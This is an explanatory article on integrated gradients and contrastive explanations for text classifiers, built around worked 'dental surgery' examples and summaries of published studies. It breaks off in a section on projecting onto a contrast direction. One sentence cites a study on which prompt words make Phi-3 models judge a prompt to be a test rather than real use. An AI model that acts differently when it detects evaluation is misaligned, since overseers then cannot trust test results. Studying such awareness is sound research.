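# Integrated gradients and contrastive explanations for text classifiers

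## What is being explained when a text classifier's prediction is explained?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Integrated gradients and contrastive explanations are two ways of explaining why it gave a particular text its label. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives every word of the text a share of the score behind the chosen label. A contrastive explanation is narrower and explains why the classifier chose that label rather than another one that the questioner names. People want such explanations to find a model's faults and to decide how far to rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) traces these two uses through the research on language models. Both kinds of explanation are post-hoc, meaning that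 they are computed after the model has been trained and without changing it.

### From a text to a label

Suppose a classifier has to assign one of three labels, dentist, surgeon or nurse, to a biography cut down to two words, "dental surgery". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in this case "dental" and "surgery". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of several hundred numbers learned in training. A stack of layers mixes these lists, so that the numbers at each position depend on all the other tokens. BERT, the 2018 Google language model on which many text classifiers are based, adds a special marker token to the text and uses that token's final list of numbers as a summary of the whole text.

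The last step turns the summary into a label. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, write it as f(x) = W·enc(x), where enc(x) is the summary of the text x and W is a grid of weights with one row per label. Multiplying the summary by a label's row gives that label's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the logits for "dental surgery" are 3 for dentist, 2 for surgeon and −1 for nurse (the numbers are invented). A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

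p(label) = e^(logit of that label) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all labels

The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, and they sum to 27.8. Dentist gets a probability of 0.72, surgeon 0.27 and nurse 0.01, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would not change any probability. The ratio of dentist's probability to surgeon's is e^(3−2), about 2.7, whatever the nurse logit is.

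Training a model of this kind takes two stages. BERT's developers first trained it on general text by hiding 15% of the tokens and having it predict them. A practitioner then turns the model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples, usually after adding only a small output layer (*The Text Classification Pipeline*, 2025). The classifier computes all its label probabilities in a single pass through the network, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes for BERT.

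A language model can instead write the label as a word, without a classification layer that has a row of weights for "dentist". Its softmax then runs over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so the probability of "dentist" depends on the scores of "the" and "teeth" as well as "surgeon". *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) uses both designs. RoBERTa (a successor of BERT) and GPT-2 were fitted with a classification layer, while T5 was trained to generate the label as text. For T5, the score to explain was the logit of the label's token. This is straightforward when the label is one token, but a label that splits into several needs a rule for combining their scores.

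The two-word biography comes from a real task. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset BIOS from 397,340 English biographies on the web, covering 28 occupations; they removed the opening sentence that names the occupation, and the classifier has to predict it from the rest. Eberle and colleagues cut BIOS down to 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations and had people mark the telling words in 100 of them. "Dental" occurred in all the dentists' biographies in that sample and "surgery" in all the surgeons', so a text with both words is a fair test of what an explanation can separate. Three other datasets recur in the experiments:

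- SST-2 has about 70,000 English texts from film reviews, each with a positive or negative label.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
- AG News has news articles to sort by topic.

### Which number?

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input token. A positive number means the token raised an output score, and a negative number means the token lowered it. A classifier has many output scores, but an attribution can explain only one at a time. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) make explicit that someone has to supply a function that turns the model's behaviour into a single number before any attribution method can run. They call this function the explanation target; here it is called the target score. Their example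 is the probability of the predicted label, with the label held fixed. If the predicted label is dentist, the method keeps tracking the probability of dentist even for altered versions of the text that the model would label surgeon.

The question "Why dentist?" does not specify which score to explain, and the choice of score can reverse the result. Suppose, unrealistically, that each word adds a fixed amount to each logit and that an empty text has logits of zero.

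| Word | Dentist logit | Surgeon logit | Nurse logit | Dentist minus surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dental | +2.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| surgery | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| total | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

Is "surgery" a reason for the label dentist? It raises the dentist logit by 1. It also cuts dentist's lead over surgeon by 1, since it does even more for surgeon. Against nurse it helps again, by 1.5. With dentist's probability as the target score the word counts against the label: delete "surgery" and the dentist logit falls from 3 to 2, yet dentist's probability rises from 0.72 to 0.82. None of these results is a mistake. They answer different questions that share the wording "why dentist?". (In a real network the words interact, and nobody can read their contributions off a table; working them out is the job of an attribution method.)

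Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, re-ran a study of image classifiers by Wang and Wang. The original study showed that, for most gradient-based methods, the explanation of a label's softmax probability is proportional to the explanation of its logit minus a weighted average of the explanations of all the other logits. The weights come from a softmax over the other labels alone. For "dental surgery", they are 0.95 for surgeon and 0.05 for nurse, so explaining the probability of dentist is implicitly very close to explaining why dentist rather than surgeon. Explaining the dentist logit involves no comparison with other labels. Eriksson and colleagues tested the difference on nine image networks. Small pixel changes that followed the logit's explanation raised the logit, while changes that followed the weighted contrast raised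 the label's probability and the accuracy. The algebra also holds for text classifiers because it depends only on softmax.

The practical effect of this choice depends on the task. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that attributions to logits and to probabilities differ for a family of methods that draw heat maps over images, and that the difference shrinks as the number of labels grows. Most of the text datasets above have few labels, so a study that doesn't state its target score is hard to interpret.

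With integrated gradients, the analyst usually explains one label's logit or probability. The method measures how much that score changes between an empty text and the real one, and divides the change among the tokens. With a contrastive explanation, the analyst explains why the model predicted one label (the fact) rather than another label the analyst chooses (the foil). The analyst either attributes the margin, which is the fact's logit minus the foil's, to the tokens, or looks for a small edit to the text that makes the model switch to the foil.

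The margin, shown in the last column of the table, is still in use. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) defines its target in the same way but divides the margin among learned concepts instead of tokens. By default, both approaches leave some questions unaddressed. Jacovi and colleagues, for instance, do not explain why a label received its particular probability, and they contrast the fact with one other label at a time rather than with a group.

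### Four qualities of an explanation

Once the target score is fixed, an explanation can still be good or bad in several ways. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches the words people would pick. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that many papers conflated the two and argued for keeping them separate, though it defines plausibility slightly more broadly, as how convincing people find the explanation. Agreement is how similar two explanations of the same prediction are. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed used in training or the choice between two synonyms.

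An explanation can be faithful and still look wrong. If a classifier uses the pronoun "she" to tell nurses from surgeons, a faithful attribution gives "she" a large score, though few people would choose that word as a reason. A classifier could learn this pattern from the medical part of BIOS, where 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. Eberle and colleagues found gendered words among the five highest-scoring tokens of their models' explanations, but none among the words that people had marked.

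The reverse failure, a plausible explanation that is unfaithful, is easy to construct. A procedure could highlight every medical term in a text by looking it up in a dictionary. In "dental surgery" it would mark both words, which seems sensible. Its output would be stable across retrainings of the classifier and would match that of any other procedure using the same dictionary. But the procedure doesn't use the classifier at all, so it would mark both words even if the classifier ignored them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the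 explanation.

The relation between stability and faithfulness is less settled. Many tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation that changes between two nearly identical texts with the same prediction must be unfaithful. But similar decisions can come from different reasoning. Two training runs may produce classifiers that both label "dental surgery" as dentist, one relying on "dental" alone and the other on both words together, and faithful explanations of the two should then differ. Instability is a reason for suspicion, but it takes further evidence to tell whether the explanation or the model changed.

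A method that does well on one quality does not necessarily do well on the others. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) compared eight post-hoc attribution methods on film reviews, using one fine-tuned model. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, SHAP had the best plausibility scores, and integrated gradients gave the most compact explanations. One model and one dataset cannot establish a general ranking, but they show that the best method can depend on which quality is measured.

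### Measuring agreement

Practitioners distrust direct comparisons between the numbers in two attributions. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them said that values from different methods are not directly comparable because the methods work on different scales. The data scientists instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. The usual measures therefore discard the raw values and compare ranks or sets. As an example, A and B are two invented attributions for the four-token text "skilled in dental surgery".

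| Token | A | Rank in A | B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skilled | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| in | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| dental | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| surgery | 1.0 | 2 | −1.0 | 4 |

Spearman rank correlation compares the two orderings over all tokens. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6D ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tokens and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here the differences are 1, 1, 0 and −2, so D is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

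Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k most important tokens that two attributions share. Krishna and colleagues select these tokens by absolute score. The top two are then "dental" and "surgery" in both A and B, so the overlap is 1, even though "surgery" has opposite signs in the two attributions. If one selects by signed score instead, B's top two become "dental" and "skilled" and the overlap drops to 0.5, so a published overlap means little unless the selection rule is given with it.

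The two measures can also give different results on longer texts. Rank correlation covers every feature, while top-k overlap covers only the highest-ranked ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses this distinction to sort its six measures. The median biography in BIOS has 72 tokens. If two attributions of that length had the same top five words but the other 67 were in random order, their rank correlation would be poor even though their top-five overlap would be 1.

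Cohen's kappa measures how much two yes-or-no selections of tokens agree beyond chance. It is defined as (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Using the signed selection, A picks "dental" and "surgery" and B picks "dental" and "skilled". Both include "dental" and both leave out "in", so they agree on two of the four tokens, and observed agreement is 0.5. Two random selections of half the tokens would also agree on half of them on average, so kappa is 0 and the overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance. In a biography of 72 tokens, two top-five lists with three words in common have a kappa of about 0.57.

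Kappa suits comparisons with people, who mark words rather than score them. Eberle and colleagues had three people annotate each biography and kept the words that a majority had marked. They then took the same number of the model's highest-scoring words and computed kappa between the two selections.

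## How does integrated gradients assign credit to words?

The simplest way to measure how much an input matters to a network's output is to take the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input number rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients are cheap because training already relies on them. Their weakness is that they describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, where the output may have stopped responding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable:

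f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that uses the gradient at that point to assign credit gives x none, even though f would be 0 if x were 0.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all points from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f.

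### The formula and its axioms

When the input has many numbers, integrated gradients moves all of them together in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x. A variable α tracks progress along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With F as the target score, the attribution of the i-th input number is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The first factor is the distance that the number travels. The integral is the average gradient along the way.

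The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, because of the chain rule. When α rises by a tiny amount, F changes by that amount times the sum of distance times gradient over all input numbers. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both the total change in F and the sum of the attributions.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms instead of experiments. They had not found an experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model, or from the odd inputs that the experiment itself created. Their main axioms each rule something out:

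- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one number only and the outputs differ, that number must get a nonzero attribution; plain gradients fail this at x = 2 above. If the function ignores a number altogether, that number must get zero.
- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however differently their developers built them. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail it. Both pass credit backwards through the layers using differences in place of gradients, and the result then depends on the internal wiring.
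- Linearity means that if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. This excludes a method under which the explanation of an averaged pair of classifiers differs from the average of their explanations. It also matters for contrastive attribution, since the margin is one logit minus another.
- Completeness rules out credit that goes missing or counts twice. It implies the first part of sensitivity.

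The straight line satisfies these axioms, but so does any other path along which every number moves from its baseline value to its real value without reversing direction. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a symmetry condition, which requires equal credit for two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always meets this condition.

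*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, but objects that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. If averages over several paths are allowed, the Shapley method, which adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, also satisfies the axioms. The two methods can assign credit very differently, as they do for the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley method gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

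### Two words that interact

In the earlier table for "dental surgery", each word added a fixed amount to each logit, which left little to work out. Suppose instead that the words reinforce each other:

dentist logit = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Here x₁ is the presence of "dental" and x₂ the presence of "surgery", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The logit is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 7 at the input (1, 1). "Dental" alone adds 3 and "surgery" alone adds 2. The other 2 is added only when both words are present, and an attribution has to divide it between them.

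The gradient is 3 + 2x₂ for "dental" and 2 + 2x₁ for "surgery". On the straight line both x₁ and x₂ equal α, so the gradients are 3 + 2α and 2 + 2α. The average of α is 0.5, so the gradients average 4 and 3. Both distances are 1, so the credit is 4 for "dental" and 3 for "surgery". Each word's credit is its own worth plus half of the shared 2.

This even split comes from the path. If we add "dental" completely before starting on "surgery", then "surgery" gets the whole bonus and the attributions are 3 and 4. In the opposite order, they are 5 and 2. Completeness holds in all three cases.

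A computer can't evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so it averages the gradient over a finite number of steps. The table compares the exact result with some approximations.

| Calculation | dental | surgery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Four steps, α = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ | 3.75 | 2.75 | 6.5 |
| Four steps, α = ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 7.5 |

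Gradient times input, an older and faster method, uses only the gradient at the real input. It credits the shared 2 to both words, so its total is 2 too high. It equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step at α = 1. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also makes this connection. The four-step sum that starts at α = 0 gives a total that is 0.5 too low. An analyst can find this error without knowing the right attributions by comparing their total with the difference between the logits at the input and the baseline, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. In this example the error is 2 divided by the number of steps, so 50 steps would reduce it to 0.04.

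The check detects an inaccurate integral, but an attribution of 7 to "dental" and 0 to "surgery" would also pass.

### From embeddings to words

A real classifier has no dial for the presence of a word. Its inputs are embeddings, and in the standard smaller version of BERT each embedding has 768 numbers, so a two-token text has 1,536 inputs. To explain a label, the analyst's software does the following:

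1. It assigns each token a baseline embedding, for instance all zeros.
2. It builds a series of in-between texts. With 50 steps, every token in the tenth of these lies a fifth of the way from its baseline embedding to its real one.
3. It runs the classifier on each in-between text and takes the gradient of the target score for every embedding number.
4. It averages these gradients over the series and multiplies each average by the real embedding number minus the baseline one.
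5. It adds up the results within each token.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, "dental" had the embedding (0.4, −1.0), and the average gradients were 5 and −2. With a zero baseline, multiplying each number by its average gradient gives 2 and 2, so the token's attribution is 4. Adding the products preserves completeness and the sign, but it can hide opposing effects. Products of 2 and −2 would sum to 0, even though both numbers affect the model's output. When the software has split a word into pieces, the analyst can add the pieces' attributions in the same way.

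A token gets no credit if its embedding is the same in the baseline and the input. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a translation system, they kept the start and end markers in the baseline, which confined the attributions to the words. They also applied it to a text classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" got high attributions for numeric answers, as it should. The method also revealed that "charles" was a trigger for yes-or-no answers, presumably because of an accident in the training data.

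In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) applied integrated gradients to a classifier of toxic comments. The classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085, and integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". They then retrained the classifier with a penalty on any nonzero attribution to words for identity groups. The probability for "I am gay" fell to 0.141, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. This is reasonable evidence that the attributions tracked something the model used, since pushing them toward zero changed its predictions in the intended direction.

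### Baseline, steps and target score

The formula leaves three choices to the user, and the baseline is the most disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image models. Text has no obvious equivalent, so they use embeddings of all zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of unimportance, even though no actual text has all-zero embeddings.

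They also recommend a baseline with a target score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself rather than a change in it. Liu and Avci instead describe the ideal baseline as an input that leaves the model maximally uncertain. No baseline can meet both criteria when there are only two labels and the target score is a probability, because a probability near zero for one label means the model is nearly certain of the other.

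Two special tokens can serve as the baseline instead of zero. Padding tokens fill up short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the mask token replaces hidden words during BERT's first stage of training. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) favours padding. Its reason is that padding occurs whatever the text or label, so models learn to treat it as uninformative. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask token. He argues that the padding embedding is untrained and so could lie arbitrarily close to some words and far from others, whereas the mask token has stood in for every kind of word.

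In the toy example, moving the baseline halfway towards "dental", to (0.5, 0), reverses the ranking of the words. The baseline logit is then 1.5, and the path covers only half the distance along the "dental" axis. The attributions become 2 for "dental" and 3.5 for "surgery", which still sum correctly to 5.5.

In Enguehard's experiments on film-review classifiers built on BERT and its relatives, integrated gradients did much better with the mask token as the baseline than with padding. The case for the mask token is weaker than it may seem, because a text made up entirely of masks is unfamiliar to BERT. In training, BERT saw only a minority of tokens masked at a time and learned to guess the hidden words, not to treat them as absent. The mask baseline is easier to justify for a model trained on heavily masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for such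 a language model, which was trained to fill in masks at every position. The paper adds that models that write text from left to right have no mask token and never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information.

Researchers nevertheless use zero baselines on such models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines which words make Microsoft's Phi-3 language models classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It uses a zero baseline and 50 steps, and attributes the difference between the two answers' logits to the words in the prompt.

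The completeness gap alone is not enough to choose between baselines. *Beyond Attention* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a transformer for gut bacteria, found much larger gaps with an all-zero baseline than with one built from the model's embeddings. The larger gaps mean that the sum approximated the integral less accurately on the path from zero, but they do not show that the embedding baseline was less informative.

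The number of steps is easier to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. More steps take more time. Liu and Avci had to compute attributions throughout training, which raised the training time from 1 minute to 6 with 10 steps and to 30 with 50 steps. Beyond a certain point, the extra precision hardly affects the ranking of words. When Enguehard increased the steps from 50 to 250 on a BERT classifier for SST-2, the average completeness error fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the scores in his tests of the explanations barely changed.

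The number of steps needed depends on whether the target score is a logit or a probability. If the toy classifier has only one other label, whose logit is always 0, the dentist probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.999 at the input. The probability curve is almost flat at the input, so gradient times input gives "dental" 0.005 and "surgery" 0.004. Integrated gradients gives them 0.29 and 0.21, which sum to the actual rise of 0.50. But the probability rises steeply at the start of the path, reaching 0.95 by the halfway point, so an accurate sum needs more steps. The four-step sum from α = 0 differs from the actual change by 7% for the logit and 30% for the probability.

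### A test with planted shortcuts

Resolving arguments about settings requires a case where the right answer is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such cases by planting tokens that reveal the label in the training data. They were motivated by a practical problem. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and a developer would want an explanation to reveal this.

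Researchers planted three kinds of shortcut: a single token that determines the label, a token that determines it only if a second token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines it. They inserted these into copies of real texts from two film-review datasets and a dataset of toxic comments, then added the copies to the originals, making each dataset 20% larger. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on the enlarged datasets. On test texts with planted tokens, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. The models trained on the enlarged datasets must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution should rank those tokens at the top.

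Bastings and colleagues ran integrated gradients in eight configurations, using either a logit or a probability as the target score, either a zero or a mask-type baseline, and either 100 or 1,000 steps. They compared these with variants of the plain gradient, gradient times input and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text. These details could change a method's performance significantly. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Four common methods applied to the same BERT model also disagreed about the word "eastwood" in a film review. One gave it the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in the middle.

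These results come from older models and do not show which settings suit a classifier trained in 2026. Planted tokens are also unusually clear-cut evidence, so a method that finds them may still do badly when a prediction depends on many weak cues. Developers can still reuse the procedure by planting a shortcut in their own data and checking which configuration recovers it.

### Must the path run through real words?

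The path from the baseline to the real text passes through embeddings that belong to no word. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) object that a model trained only on the embeddings of real words may respond to these points in meaningless ways, which would add meaningless gradients to the average.

The remedy is a bent path that stays near actual words. Starting from the real word, the algorithm searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable next word. It then adjusts any numbers in that neighbour's embedding that do not lie between the word's and the baseline's, so that each number moves in only one direction along the path. The adjusted embedding becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the neighbour. Completeness still holds, as it does for any such path.

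Sanyal and Ren compared their method with ordinary integrated gradients, using padding as the baseline. They tested nine pairings of a model with a dataset, combining BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with three collections of film reviews, SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. They scored explanations mainly by erasure, which means removing the top-ranked 20% of words and measuring how far the prediction fell. They report better results in eight of the nine pairings. For DistilBERT on SST-2, removing the top words typically cut the predicted label's probability to 39% of its original value with the ordinary method and 28% with theirs.

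The paper's own analysis raises doubts about why the method did better. The correlation between the path's distance to the nearest real words and the erasure score averaged only 0.32, and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine pairings. For DistilBERT on IMDB, a version that picked its stops at random from the entire vocabulary achieved about nine tenths of the improvement.

Enguehard's more damaging results came from repeating the comparison with the mask token as the baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients then beat the bent path in all nine pairings on two of the three erasure measures. The advantage of passing near real words seems to have depended on the padding baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) nevertheless proposes another word-like path, made by spacing points evenly along the straight line and moving each one to a nearby word.

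Enguehard sees a different fault in the path, which moves all the words from their baseline embeddings to their real ones at once. Halfway along, the model receives a blend of the two embeddings for every word, and the combination may mean something quite different from the original text. His sequential version moves only one word at a time, from the mask embedding to its real one, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It repeats this for every word and then rescales the scores.

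When only one word moves, completeness applies to that word alone, so its attribution before rescaling equals the target score of the full text minus the target score with that word masked. For "dental surgery" the attributions are 7 − 2 = 5 and 7 − 3 = 4. They sum to 9 because the method counts the shared 2 twice, so they no longer satisfy completeness for the whole text. If the integral is exact, the path also has no effect on a word's score, and masking each word in turn and rerunning the classifier would give the same numbers without gradients.

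In the erasure tests, the sequential version beat ordinary integrated gradients on most measures in most of the nine pairings. These tests favour it because they remove words, and it in effect measures what happens when a word is removed. It is slow because the computation grows with the number of words. Explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on a single graphics processor. Cutting the steps from 50 to 10 makes it faster, and on SST-2 this faster version still scored better than ordinary integrated gradients given the same computing time.

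*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces both the baseline and the path. The method selects a reference example with a different label, then alters the input in small steps so that the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer moves closer to its output for the reference. The final altered input is the baseline, and the steps leading to it form the path. This is meant to avoid long stretches where the probability barely changes, because gradients there can add noise in a real network. In the two-label example above, the second half of the straight path accounts for only 9% of the rise in probability. The counterfactual baseline also makes the explanation partly contrastive, because it resembles an example with another label rather than an empty input.

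There is little evidence for this method on text. Zhuo and Ge report better attributions than earlier methods on six datasets, but only one of these, a collection of questions, consists of text. Because the path depends on an inner layer, the method can also give different attributions to two networks with identical outputs, which violates implementation invariance.

Two methods from 2026 apply integrated gradients inside the network. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute it at every layer, using the numbers that enter the layer in place of the word embeddings. They combine the results with the gradients of the attention weights, which control how much each position takes from the others, and then chain the layers together. On film reviews in which people had marked the telling words, the highest-scoring tokens matched those marks better than those from ordinary integrated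 gradients. This makes the new scores more plausible, but does not show whether they are more faithful to the model. In one example, ordinary integrated gradients gave much of the credit to BERT's marker token, and the new method shifted it to "absolutely" and "amazing". The new scores are easier to read, but the ordinary ones are not obviously wrong, because BERT does base its label on the marker token's position. Because the new method also rescales the scores at every layer, they no longer sum to the change in the target score.

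Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, trace how much each token contributes to the representation of every other token within a single layer of BERT, rather than to a label. Their target score is the distance that this representation, a list of numbers, moves from its baseline position. They then check whether the contributions through the layer's two main parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, combine to match those of the whole layer. The baseline for the attention part affected the match by far the most, and the best choice was the embedding of the token that receives the information, rather than zero.

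## How does a contrastive explanation answer why this label rather than that one?

In the philosophy of explanation, the fact is the event that someone wants explained, and the foil is an alternative that did not happen. Jacovi and colleagues draw on the work of Peter Lipton and Tim Miller. Lipton, a philosopher, wrote in 1990 about explaining why one event occurred instead of another. In a 2019 review of the social sciences, Miller found that people typically explain things this way.

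A hiring decision illustrates the idea. A full account of why a company hired a woman would include her degree, her experience and the fact that she applied. An explanation of why the company hired her rather than turning her down can omit the application, because she had applied in either case. An explanation of why it hired her rather than a rival with a similar degree can omit the degree. Specifying the alternative outcome, called the foil, lets the explainer leave out the causes that both outcomes share, which makes the explanation shorter and easier to follow.

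Jacovi and colleagues add that people tend to assume a foil even when none is stated. A reader who sees the highlighted words behind the label "dentist" may take them as reasons against "surgeon", when the words only distinguish "dentist" from "accountant". Naming the foil removes this ambiguity.

The margin between the two logits works similarly. If the word "clinic" raised the dentist and surgeon logits by 1 each, the margin would not change and the word would score 0 in the contrastive explanation. The match with the philosophical idea is loose, though, because only equal contributions cancel. In the first "dental surgery" table, "surgery" supports both labels but supports surgeon more strongly, so it stays in the contrastive explanation with a score of −1.

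### Attributing a difference

The simplest way to make an attribution method contrastive is to give it a difference between two scores to explain. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this for three existing methods. They worked on language models that predict the next word, so their fact is the predicted word and their foil is another word, but the formulas apply equally to labels. Let q_fact and q_foil be the model's output scores for the two, and let x_i be the embedding of the i-th token. Two of the methods start from the gradient of the difference:

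g_i = gradient of (q_fact − q_foil) with respect to x_i

- The contrastive gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in g_i.
- Contrastive gradient times input multiplies each number in g_i by the matching number in x_i and adds up the products.
- Contrastive erasure sets the token's embedding to zero and reruns the model. The score is (drop in q_fact) − (drop in q_foil).

Yin and Neubig mention the logit as one possible output score. The difference between the two labels' logits is the margin, while the difference between their probabilities also depends on the logits of all the other labels.

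The earlier example of two words reinforcing each other shows how the methods behave. The dentist logit is still 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ stands for "dental" and x₂ for "surgery". Suppose the surgeon logit is x₁ + 5x₂. When both words are present, the logits are 7 and 6, so the margin is 1.

| Method | Why dentist? dental | Why dentist? surgery | Why dentist rather than surgeon? dental | Why dentist rather than surgeon? surgery |
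|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Erasure | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 |

Without a foil, the two words look almost equally important. With surgeon as the foil, "surgery" counts slightly against the label, but the gradient norm cannot show this because it discards signs. The other two methods agree here only because the example is simple. In a real network, erasure measures how much the output changes when a token is removed, while the gradient only approximates that change. Erasure is usually slower because it needs an extra run of the model for every token.

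The contrastive scores in the last two rows sum to 3, but the margin rises only from 0 for an empty text to 1 for the full text. Both methods count the shared bonus of 2 twice, as they do without a foil.

Yin and Neubig's main example is the unfinished sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because a verb after it must end in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" have the same ending, so "from" cannot explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than either of them. The contrastive scores credit "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". In their tests on grammatical examples, the contrastive scores also generally identified the relevant word better than the ordinary ones.

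A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so much of its evidence only rules out implausible words. A classifier with two labels has only one possible foil, so naming it adds no information. Contrastive explanations should therefore help more on BIOS, which has many occupations, than on a film-review dataset such as SST-2.

### Projecting onto the contrast

Jacovi and colleagues place the contrast inside the model. With h for the network's summary of the text and w for a label's row of weights, they define the contrastive direction as

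u = w_fact − w_foil

The product u·h is then the margin. Next they project h onto u, which means keeping only the part of h that points along u and setting the rest to zero:

projected h = u (u·h) ÷ (u·u)

Multiplying the result by u gives u·h again, so the projection leaves the margin exactly as it was.

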